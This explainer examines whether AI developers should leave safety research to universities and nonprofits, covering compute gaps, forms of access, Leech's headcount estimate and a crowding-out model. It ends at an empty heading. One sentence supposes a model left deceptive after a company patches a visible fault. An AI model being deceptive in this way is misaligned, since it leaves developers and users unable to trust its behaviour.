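# Leaving AI safety research to universities and other outside researchers: incentives, access and results

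## Who does AI safety research, and what it means to hand it off

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train and sell the large models that most of this research is about. These developers employ their own safety researchers. They also give money, free use of their models and sometimes office space to outside researchers at universities, nonprofits, smaller companies and government institutes. A developer delegates safety work when it relies on outside researchers for work it could do or pay for itself. No developer is known to have handed over all of its safety work, so delegation is a matter of degree.

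### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do the same things faster or more cheaply. A team looking for a training method that raises a model's scores in mathematics is doing capabilities research, while a team that tests whether the same model would tell a stranger how to make a nerve agent, and then looks for a way to make it refuse, is doing safety research.

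Plenty of work makes a model both safer and more useful, and training it to follow instructions is the standard example. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this stage, known as pre-training, it does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Afterwards the model does what its user asks far more often. This is progress in alignment, the part of safety research concerned with making systems act as their designers and users intend, and it also makes the model worth paying for. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, includes both purposes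 in its definition of this later stage, which can "improve alignment, or optimize performance on particular tasks".

Because safety research overlaps with commercial work, any claim about the size of a company's safety effort depends on what the company counts. A developer can report a large effort if it counts instruction-following as safety work, but with the same staff it would report a much smaller one if it counted only work with no commercial use.

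### Who the outside researchers are

Here, an outside researcher is anyone who does safety research and does not work for the developer whose models are under study. The field has had outside researchers from the start, and many of them were not academics. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about 25 years ago. Universities got involved slowly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016, but David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Students no longer dismiss it, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment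 research with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

Nonprofits now do much of the best-known outside work. METR tests what frontier models, the most capable at a given time, can do. Redwood Research works on, among other things, ways of using a model safely even if it is working against its users. According to Transformer, such groups exist because neither universities nor companies suited the people in them. Universities pay badly (the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI) and publish slowly, while companies have products to sell. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in frontier AI research.

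These categories are loose. Apollo Research, for example, has tested unreleased models for developers for signs of deception, much as a commercial testing firm would, and people often class it as a firm, but Transformer lists it with the nonprofits. Government bodies are easier to place. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, uses its own staff and public money to test frontier models, and also funds research by others.

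Many outside researchers have worked for the developers. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and the group grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Much of the field's money comes from a small circle of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticises the closeness of the whole community. The people Transformer spoke to thought that those involved generally handled these ties in good faith. Still, researchers who don't work for a developer may have friends or former colleagues who do, and may later take a job at one themselves.

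### How the leading models left the universities

This would matter less if universities could still build leading models. Until 2014, academia produced more of each year's notable machine learning models than industry did, according to *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, industry produced 51 and academia 15. For 2025, Stanford HAI credits industry with 87 of 95 models (91.6%), collaborations between industry and academia with five, academia alone with one, and other sources with two. These counts come from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which selects models by criteria such as technical advance, historical significance and citations. The list keeps changing as Epoch adds older models, but no plausible revision would put academia ahead of industry for 2025.

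Universities wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry wrote 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI's count of papers whose authors' affiliations it could identify. But universities can no longer build the AI systems that many of those papers are about.

Cost is the main reason. Klyman and colleagues estimate that Google spent under $1,000 in 2017 on its first transformer, the design behind today's language models, and almost $200 million on computing for its 2023 model, Gemini Ultra. Public money did not keep up. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) notes that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Higher spending drew researchers to industry. Klyman and colleagues report that new AI PhDs were as likely to enter academia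 as industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry.

The gap in computing power is even wider. AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and computing power is usually measured against one Nvidia H100, a chip in wide use since 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. These numbers are rough (the range for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million) and include the chips that answer customers' questions. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and training, which would be about 870,000 H100s on the central estimate.

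In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what computing resources they had. They typically had four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media in April 2024, and most respondents were doctoral students. Its figures are also per experiment, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's total. Comparing whole institutions is fairer. Princeton announced in 2024 that it would buy 300 H100s, and Meta announced the same week that it would buy 350,000. The largest academic holding in the survey was a planned pool of 10,000 GPUs for all Swiss universities, a little over 1% of OpenAI's estimated research share.

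Renting chips does not close the gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that anyone can rent them from a cloud company, but that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can cost more than an academic group can afford. Governments offer some shared computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Divided among that many users, the computing is enough for experiments but not for training frontier models.

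How much this hampers safety research depends on the kind of research. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that academic hardware can do more than most academics assume. Training Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), originally took 64 GPUs three days. With careful tuning, four good GPUs can reproduce it in 18 days. A model from the same family with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days. The largest models whose developers still report a size have around a trillion parameters. So a university group can train small models from scratch and watch how unwanted behaviour arises in them. It can also study the internals of models that others have released for download, up to the size that fits on its machines.

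A university cannot study a leading company's newest model without the company's permission. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, which lets a user send text over the internet and get an answer back without seeing how the model works. They released 80 of the 95 without the code used to train them. Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities should give up competing at the frontier and concentrate on judging what others build. That may be sound advice, but universities would still need developers' cooperation to judge closed models.

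### The forms a hand-off can take

Cooperation comes in several forms. The table runs from the loosest to the closest and gives the usual terms, from which individual agreements depart.

| Form | What the developer does | Who sets the question | Who pays | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Releases papers, code or model weights for anyone to build on | The outside researcher | The researcher's own employer or funder | The researcher, freely |
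| Cash grant | Gives money for a project | The researcher, within topics the developer picks | The developer | Normally the researcher |
| API credits | Gives free or discounted use of its models | The researcher, within the terms of use | The developer for the model; someone else for salaries | Normally the researcher |
| Fellowship | Supports and mentors a researcher for some months | The fellow and the developer's mentors together | The developer | Fellow and mentors, often jointly |
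| Deeper model access | Opens more of a model than the public gets | The researcher, once the developer approves the project | Often the researcher's funder; the developer gives staff time | The researcher, often after a check for confidential material |
| Contracted testing | Asks an outside group to test a model, often before release | Mainly the developer, or both by agreement | Usually the developer; government institutes pay their own way | Whoever the contract names, often the developer in its own report |
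| Embedded evaluator | Lets an outsider work inside for a time, with unreleased models and records | Both in advance, with room for the evaluator to follow leads | Either side, or a third party | The evaluator, within limits agreed beforehand |

A developer that funds research through grants influences it mostly by choosing the topics and winners; after that, the researcher is fairly free. Credits seem to leave researchers even freer, but they support only research that can be done through an API. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, criticizes commercial APIs for not giving access to the models themselves, which limits what anyone can study. The report also describes a closer arrangement, joint projects and student internships, through which some academics use company clusters of hundreds to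 tens of thousands of GPUs. Student interns are company employees while they have this access.

Another weakness of credits is that hardly anyone checks how they are used. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits for outside researchers. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long the access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone had used it or what it produced. Most of the programmes serve science in general rather than safety research, and Lavinda, the sole author, relied on AI models to code the documents. She also followed one award of her own, a shared workspace for 25 people, though a single case proves little. Her university's rules required a review even of free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting the review she had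 received only an automatic ticket. A developer can truthfully announce how many credits it has awarded when nobody, including the developer, knows how much research they produced.

Towards the bottom of the table, the outsider sees more and the developer has more control over what becomes public. The effect of that control is easiest to judge from how companies treat their own staff. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts before release. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a finding would look, and that the process affected which projects people took on, since few wanted to spend months on something they might never get cleared. This is one person's account of one company. An outsider with a grant and a university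 post doesn't go through that review, but one who has signed a testing contract may face some version of it.

### What the dispute is about

All the companies named above do some safety research, and nobody in this debate claims that developers do none. Transformer counts them among the places where such work increasingly happens. Chesterman and Loy, citing earlier work, describe corporate research as tilted towards alignment and testing before release, with less support for problems that appear once a model is in use, such as bias. Much of it is also hard to compare across companies, because developers rarely disclose their alignment tests or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) on a common set of benchmarks, according to the 2026 AI Index as quoted by AI News. The disagreement is therefore over how much of the work outsiders should do, on what conditions, and whether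 their doing it makes developers do more or less.

Supporters of the present arrangement argue that safety research goes better when developers and outsiders divide the work, because outsiders add independence, more researchers and ideas that no company has in-house. Critics reply that outside research gives developers cheap labour and a good reputation, and so lets them put less effort into safety than they otherwise would have to. Others think outside research is indispensable but should not depend on developers' goodwill. They want researchers to have a right to access, and funding that no developer controls.

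## The case for dividing the work between developers and outside researchers

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute had set up the year before. In the announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026), OpenAI argues that developers should do the alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that this research should be closely tied to building and releasing models. OpenAI also writes that "labs do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of inquiry, and that independent teams should test different assumptions and follow conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans.

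In economics, a party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than others would. OpenAI's staff might be better at theory than most professors, but it could still make sense to leave theory to the professors, because theory would take the staff's time away from experiments that only they can run. So supporters of dividing the work need to show only that outsiders do useful work that developers would otherwise leave undone, even if outsiders aren't better at any of it.

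OpenAI stands to benefit from this view, but people without a developer's backing hold it too. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and a smaller group, Timaeus, founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its only funder so far is Coefficient Giving, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026). The founders wrote in their launch statement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), that some problems are best tackled inside developers, by people close to frontier models, and others in universities, nonprofits or other firms.

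### What outsiders can add

Resolution's founders think most safety research at the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They decided against joining a company, partly because they expected urgent work on current models to pull them away from anything else.

Suppose five approaches to alignment each have a one-in-ten chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. OpenAI makes the same point when it asks for "uncorrelated" outside work.

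Some evidence suggests that company research covers a narrower range of topics. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found AI research narrowing as industry's role in it grew, though that doesn't prove that one caused the other. But outside researchers also tend to concentrate on the same topics. Many have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the computations inside a model do. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called this surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, moving research out of the companies won't produce much variety unless the funders also want it.

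Of the different approaches that outside researchers could add, OpenAI and Resolution both ask most for theory. Companies mostly align models by trial and error, training a model, watching what it does and correcting what they don't like. Resolution's founders accept that this works, but it offers no principled way to predict when it will stop working, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently on long tasks in the world. They would like something closer to a guarantee. One candidate is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. A guarantee for debate would state that, with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level.

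Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this type for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models. Resolution, which does not expect to prove them for neural networks either, plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as it can. Its founders concede that their proofs will be about toy cases and will always need experiments alongside them. If present methods keep working, much of this effort will have been unnecessary. OpenAI is helping to fund it anyway because nobody yet knows which methods will last.

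Some of the theory has to come from other disciplines, and grants let researchers in those fields work on alignment without leaving their posts. For example, a debate may have a safe equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, but training may never reach it. Whether it does is a question for game theorists as well as for people who study learning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape the behaviour of self-interested parties. They want to know, among other things, whether designers can influence an AI system by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which isn't possible with people. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that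 adjusts a model's numbers during training. Usually nobody can predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Theirs is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict and steer.

Outsiders are also freer to criticise. Resolution's founders gave this as their other reason for staying independent, writing that if they find only obstacles to alignment, "we might need to yell", which is easier from outside. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that such groups need independence so that they can raise the alarm if they think the companies are doing something dangerous. Staff are less free to do this. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company held claims about AI's downsides to a much higher standard than claims about how good it would become. The Linux Foundation's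 *From Campus to Community Part 3* adds that regulators and the public will not trust tests that come from the company being tested, however good the tests are.

Working at a distance from AI companies has a drawback, though, because independent critics are most useful when they have seen the systems they criticise. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), some sceptical researchers pointed out that frontier companies answer to investors rather than reviewers, and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Others said that people inside a company remember sceptics' objections from two and four years ago that turned out to be false. One interviewee found it ironic that academics seemed less well informed about AI's progress than many members of the public.

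Developers also benefit directly from university training, because most new AI PhDs go to industry. Klyman and colleagues want universities to lead in training the next generation of researchers, and few other places do this work. Resolution, for example, plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need much mentoring, and its founders admit that competing for the few experienced people available may leave beginners worse off. University training has a weakness too. In the discussion under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post by PabloAMC, one participant expected doctoral students to get better mentoring than people at nonprofits do, but mostly on problems that don't matter for safety.

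Finally, every developer can use what outsiders publish. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* treats open science as a public good and expresses concern that competition now leads companies to keep more of their results to themselves. A safety method that one company keeps secret protects only that company's users. Resolution says it will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could also be used for harm.

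The history of today's main alignment method fits a division of labour quite well. Academics formalised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind later helped turn it into reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. But this step, which produced a usable alignment method, took place inside companies when they published more freely than they do now.

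### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

All these arguments concern people who set out to do safety research. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued that many academics contribute without meaning to. He was responding to the common claim that hardly anyone worked on the problem. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, for example, had put the number at fewer than 100 in 2017. That figure covered mainly people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

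Leech's argument is that ordinary academic work overlaps with safety work. If a little noise can reliably make a system fail, the system is both unsafe and a poor product, so researchers who fix the fault advance safety whatever their motive. He then assumed that some of what researchers learn about present systems will help with far more capable ones. To estimate the share of academic AI research that is relevant, he used the formula

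SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims at capabilities, and CS is the part of it that overlaps with work on making current systems safe. S is the share that aims directly at the safety of current systems, and SL is the part of that work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech multiplied the result by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at roughly 84,000 to 103,000. He then assumed that a unit of this incidental work is worth 80% less than a unit of work aimed at the long-term problem.

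Academia's contribution to safety could be large even if only a small share of academics do relevant work. One review of safety research in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community. If each academic's work is discounted by 80%, 550 academics doing relevant work would match them, which is less than 0.7% of Leech's lower figure for the field. Leech had high confidence that the contribution was notable but low confidence in the particular numbers.

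Commenters mostly disputed the discount. One, called Buck, thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value, and gave Leech roughly a 30% chance of being right about the proportions. If 5% of the 84,000 academics were doing relevant work (an illustrative figure), Buck's split would make each of them about 1% as productive as one of the 110 dedicated researchers, a discount of about 99%. Another commenter, Vojta, would not have been surprised if working on a relevant topic for the wrong reasons made the work anywhere from 10% to 98% less useful, a range that leaves the formula's result very uncertain.

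Buck also argued that Leech's own examples weakened his case. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including a method for inferring what someone wants from how they behave. He had also named two pieces of dedicated safety work from a single year that he thought were more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only those he happened to know. Other commenters objected that much academic work speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety, and that a large total can hide neglect of an essential part. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the central point but noted that most causes get unintended help from neighbouring fields, so such help doesn't by itself make AI safety less neglected than other causes.

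Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He expected industry to become a bigger player in safety than academia, and he asked for any measure of productivity that could replace his headcount. Citations are one such measure, though a poor one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that, after accounting for topic, the odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times as high for company papers on generative AI as for academic ones. Companies' lead in total citations was even greater in research on safety and reliability. Fame and access to popular models also bring citations, so these figures probably overstate the companies' lead.

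Leech's estimate compares people who aim at safety with people who don't, so it supports the division of labour less than it first seems to. He grouped the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind with the nonprofits and the university groups that work on safety full-time. The estimate gives developers a reason to read widely in academic AI research, but it can't show how much work they should leave to outsiders.

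### Why developers should keep much of the work

The main argument for inside work is that a safety method has to fit the system it is meant for. One reply to Leech compared outsiders to the Wright brothers, who could have offered little advice on making a modern jet safe. On this view, only the engineers who build an advanced AI system can know what making it safe requires. OpenAI makes a milder version of the argument. It releases gradually more capable models, strengthens safeguards as it goes, and says that this reveals problems early and shows what works in practice. Outsiders can't test a promising method this way. Resolution's founders, who have good reason to favor outside theory, concede that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet affected how developers train frontier models.

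Some of the evidence also exists only inside companies, which hold records of how very large numbers of people use their models. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of research with human subjects in AI safety and ethics, describes this advantage as hard to overstate. Several interviewees nonetheless doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research. One thought that companies should become more academic if they want rigorous results and not "just internal A-B testing" (trying two versions of a product on users).

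The newest models also exist only at the companies until release, and Resolution expects some to stay out of general use for long periods afterwards. A developer may refuse to share such a model with a group whose security is weak, and may be unable to share it at all if someone else also has a say. Security is one of Resolution's reasons for being large, since a big organisation can spread the cost over many projects. Working for a developer doesn't guarantee access either. Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

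Another argument for inside work is that academic incentives steer researchers away from the central safety problems. In a discussion of Leon Lang's *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), one commenter said that the serious venues in computer science mostly publish demonstrations that something works, or theories of something already observed. Because doctoral students and their supervisors need to publish in those venues, he expected academic safety research to concentrate on current systems, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make bombs. He could hardly imagine a student getting enough papers for a dissertation out of the risk of human extinction. A commenter named Simon had made a similar complaint under PabloAMC's post. He thought academics choose parts of the problem that don't take long to solve and never get to the core difficulties.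 He allowed that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but thought the world needed a solution in ten.

PabloAMC thought the same pressure was healthy. Academia asks for well-defined problems and concrete solutions, and he thought safety research had too few of either. One reader of his post suggested that the safety community state the problems and academics solve them. The reader's model was ImageNet, a large public set of labelled pictures that gave researchers a common test of image recognition. AlexNet, a program built by a university team, famously did well on it. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, and that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. PabloAMC answered that academics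 had produced the most important methods in interpretability more broadly.

Byrnes's practical advice, to judge each project by its content and the people doing it, holds up better than either generalisation. A donor can compare a grant to a particular professor for a particular project with projects elsewhere. But Byrnes suspected that if a donor endowed a chair in AI safety, the university would spend the money on work its professors already planned and mention "AGI safety" in the press release.

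The complaint about publishing applies to universities but not to METR or Redwood Research, whose staff don't need journal papers to keep their jobs. It also doesn't show that companies choose better problems. Company researchers have release dates to meet, and Resolution's founders fear the pressure to do urgent work there for much the same reason that Simon fears the pressure to publish.

### Whether academia can help with the hardest problems

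Besides criticizing incentives, Simon expected highly capable AI to be quite different from the machine learning of 2022, so aligning existing systems would teach researchers little about it. He thought the field needed a few people who understood the problem as deeply as Paul Christiano far more than it needed many good academics. Lukas, another participant, supported this view by arguing that when a field has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, progress tends to come from one person or a small group in constant contact. He added that giving simplified problems to more people may not help, because anyone who can simplify the problem without losing what makes it hard may already have done the hardest part.

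PabloAMC replied that breakthroughs come to people who understand a problem in detail, and that academic work supplies that detail. He also thought it foolish to bet everything on advanced AI being unlike deep learning, which was then the only approach that looked workable. Developers have since kept building their most capable models with deep learning, which supports his view, though future systems could still be different.

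One commenter on Lang's post agreed that most academic safety research would be near-term and flawed, and that some of it would accidentally speed up capabilities. But he thought that 0.05% of it, or one paper in 2,000, might prove critical because academia is so large. He also wanted a better system for picking out those papers, since they help only if someone finds them. Someone replying to Leech was more hopeful, arguing that answers to fundamental mathematical or philosophical questions often come by luck to people who are free to follow their curiosity and happen to know the right things.

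Daniel Murfet's career supports both sides of the argument over leaving safety research to universities. He developed his expertise in academia, but gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment full-time, directing research at Timaeus. He is now one of Resolution's founders.

If Simon was right that work on present systems teaches little about future ones, his argument would also count against the developers, because much of their alignment research consists of experiments on present systems. His view best supports funding a few independent theorists, which is close to what OpenAI says it wants from outsiders.

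### What the position assumes

Dividing the work makes AI safer only if outside research adds to what developers do themselves. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* (2026) that the company's support for the Alignment Project "complements our internal alignment work". But OpenAI did not commit to any level of internal effort when it announced the grant. If it cut its own theoretical work because outsiders had taken it up, the total amount of research might not grow.

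Outsiders also need enough access to do their share of the work. A mathematician proving theorems about debate needs little from a developer at first, but anyone checking whether the theorems describe a frontier model needs a good deal. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, the prevention of harm from dangerous germs and toxins. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Up to two thirds of the laboratory's support, by announced value, is therefore credits and access that only the companies can provide.

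Developers also have to use what outsiders find. OpenAI most wants outsiders to pursue ideas that fit no company's plans, but these are the hardest for a developer to adopt because no team there is already waiting to use them. If such an idea works, someone at the company must notice it, test it on a frontier model and persuade colleagues to change a training process that already produces a product they can sell.

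## The case that outside research lets developers do less themselves

A developer that gets useful safety research free from outsiders can add it to its own work or use it to replace some of that work. Critics of the present arrangement expect developers to replace a good deal. They suspect developers of free-riding, which means benefiting from work that others pay for. Economists call the resulting drop in a company's own effort crowding out. Even managers who sincerely want a safe product may cancel a project once a university has published the same result.

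### Why a developer might spend too little in the first place

Critics would worry less about outside research replacing developers' own safety work if developers already did plenty of it. They doubt this mainly because a developer collects most of the profit from a more capable model but pays for only part of the harm if something goes wrong. A company can lose no more than it owns, and a serious accident could cost everyone else much more than that. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models developers racing to build a new AI system, concludes that those who don't bear the full risk may move money from safety to performance to improve their chance of being first. If safety reduces performance only slightly, the developers in the model keep it high even when they are closely matched. If it reduces performance a lot, which the paper considers more likely, subsidies that help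 a trailing developer catch up make things worse, because closely matched developers neglect safety more.

Harm that companies don't have to pay for is only part of the explanation. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate it from rivalry. In his model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on capabilities research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75%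 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs to the model, not findings.

Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. The contest accounts for less if Gan removes the unpaid harm first. Averaged over both orders, it explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the racing companies start from a 25% chance of catastrophe. So a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would still have a reason to hurry. Gan holds safety effort fixed in his main results and doesn't model crowding out, but he does test the effect of extra safety work during a race. If every company spent 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%.

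A developer also has trouble keeping the benefits of safety research to itself. Rivals can copy a method once it is public, and they gain from fewer disasters even if they never learn how it works. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) used data on 800,000 company publications and the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. It found that companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. That study covers corporate science in general. Capability advances also spread between AI companies, through products, new hires, hacking and conversations at parties, according to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Leaks discourage safety research more than capabilities research only if developers guard safety research less closely.

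Companies could avoid the problem by sharing the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that developers also pool computing power, tests and incident reports. It suggests that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter them even where the fear is unfounded.

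Capability is also easier to measure than safety, and therefore easier to reward. A team that improves a model's mathematics can point to a higher score, but a safety team that prevents an accident may have no measurable result. Safety scores can also mislead. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks track general capability, so a developer can improve its safety scores just by training a more capable model. The paper recommends that developers not claim better safety unless they have made "differential progress", meaning progress on safety beyond what greater capability brings. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) sets a similar standard for safety researchers, whose work should improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway.

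### How outside work could replace inside work

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to outsiders. A developer has some commercial reasons to pay for safety, because accidents damage its brand and bring lawsuits and regulation. So it spends on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If an outsider produces something the developer would have paid for, the developer no longer needs to pay for it. The outsider's work has changed who did the research, and the post puts its real impact at roughly zero.

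The post adds that the developer will probably spend the money it saves on racing faster. When the work is public, every company that uses it saves money. The author gives this little weight because developers' safety budgets are already small.

The argument doesn't apply to safety research that helps to prevent extinction but does little to protect a product. Developers have little commercial reason to fund such research, so outsiders who do it aren't replacing work that developers would otherwise do. The post gives ambitious, long-term alignment research as an example, and OpenAI asks outsiders for much the same kind of work. The critic and the company would therefore fund rather similar projects, although they disagree about the arrangement as a whole. The critic objects to outside work on problems that developers already have good reason to solve, such as stopping current models from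 taking harmful actions.

The post also acknowledges that commercially useful safety work may be better when done by people who care about the outcome than when a company funds it for commercial reasons alone. For instance, a company might patch a visible fault in a way that leaves the model deceptive. In that case, outside work would improve the result even if every hour of it replaced an hour of company work.

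### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. A developer chooses an amount of safety effort, s, and outsiders supply an amount e for free. An accident would do damage D, of which the developer pays a share λ. Each unit of the developer's effort costs it c. Suppose at first that inside and outside effort simply add up, so that the probability of an accident is

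exp(−(s + e))

With no effort from anyone an accident is certain, and each further unit, whoever supplies it, removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

The developer wants to minimise the cost of its effort plus its expected share of the damage, cs + λD × exp(−(s + e)). It stops adding effort when a little more would cost exactly as much as it saved, which happens when

s + e = ln(λD/c)

The right-hand side does not contain e, so the developer's target for total effort is the same however much outsiders do, and the developer supplies whatever they leave undone. If λD/c is 7.39, the target is 2. Without outside help, the developer supplies both units, and the risk is 13.5%. When outsiders supply one unit, the developer supplies only the other, which halves its safety costs but leaves the risk at 13.5%.

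Now suppose outside work makes inside work more effective, for example by producing a better test, which the developer's staff then have to run. The probability of an accident becomes exp(−s(1 + e)). If e is 1, each unit of the developer's effort counts double. The developer again cuts its effort, from 2 to 1.35, but the risk falls by half.

| Situation | Outside effort (e) | Developer's effort (s) | Risk of an accident |
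|---|---|---|---|
| No outside work | 0 | 2 | 13.5% |
| Outside work adds to inside work | 1 | 1 | 13.5% |
| Outside work multiplies inside work | 1 | 1.35 | 6.8% |
| Developer pays for all damage, no outside work | 0 | 4.3 | 1.4% |

In both cases with outside work, the developer does less than before, but the world is no safer in one and the danger has halved in the other. A smaller safety team therefore doesn't by itself prove harm. To judge whether outside research has made things worse, one has to know what kind of work it was or what happened to the risk.

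Some developers might respond to outside research by doing more themselves. If λD/c is only 1.5, a developer with no outside help makes an effort of 0.41. Outside work that doubles the value of its effort raises that to 0.55, because safety work that was barely worth doing now achieves more. When outside effort only adds to the developer's, enough of it will still lower the risk. With three outside units the risk is 5%, but the developer does nothing and outsiders do all the safety work.

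The last row of the table assumes that the developer used to pay for a tenth of the damage (λ = 0.1) and now pays for all of it. Its target rises from 2 to 4.3. If outsiders then supplied one unit, the developer would still cut its own effort by one unit, to 3.3, and the risk would stay at 1.4%. Crowding out would still be complete, but it would matter much less because the developer's target would account for all the damage. Most of the danger in this example comes from the low target, and much less from outside help.

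### Tsoy's model of providers and their customers

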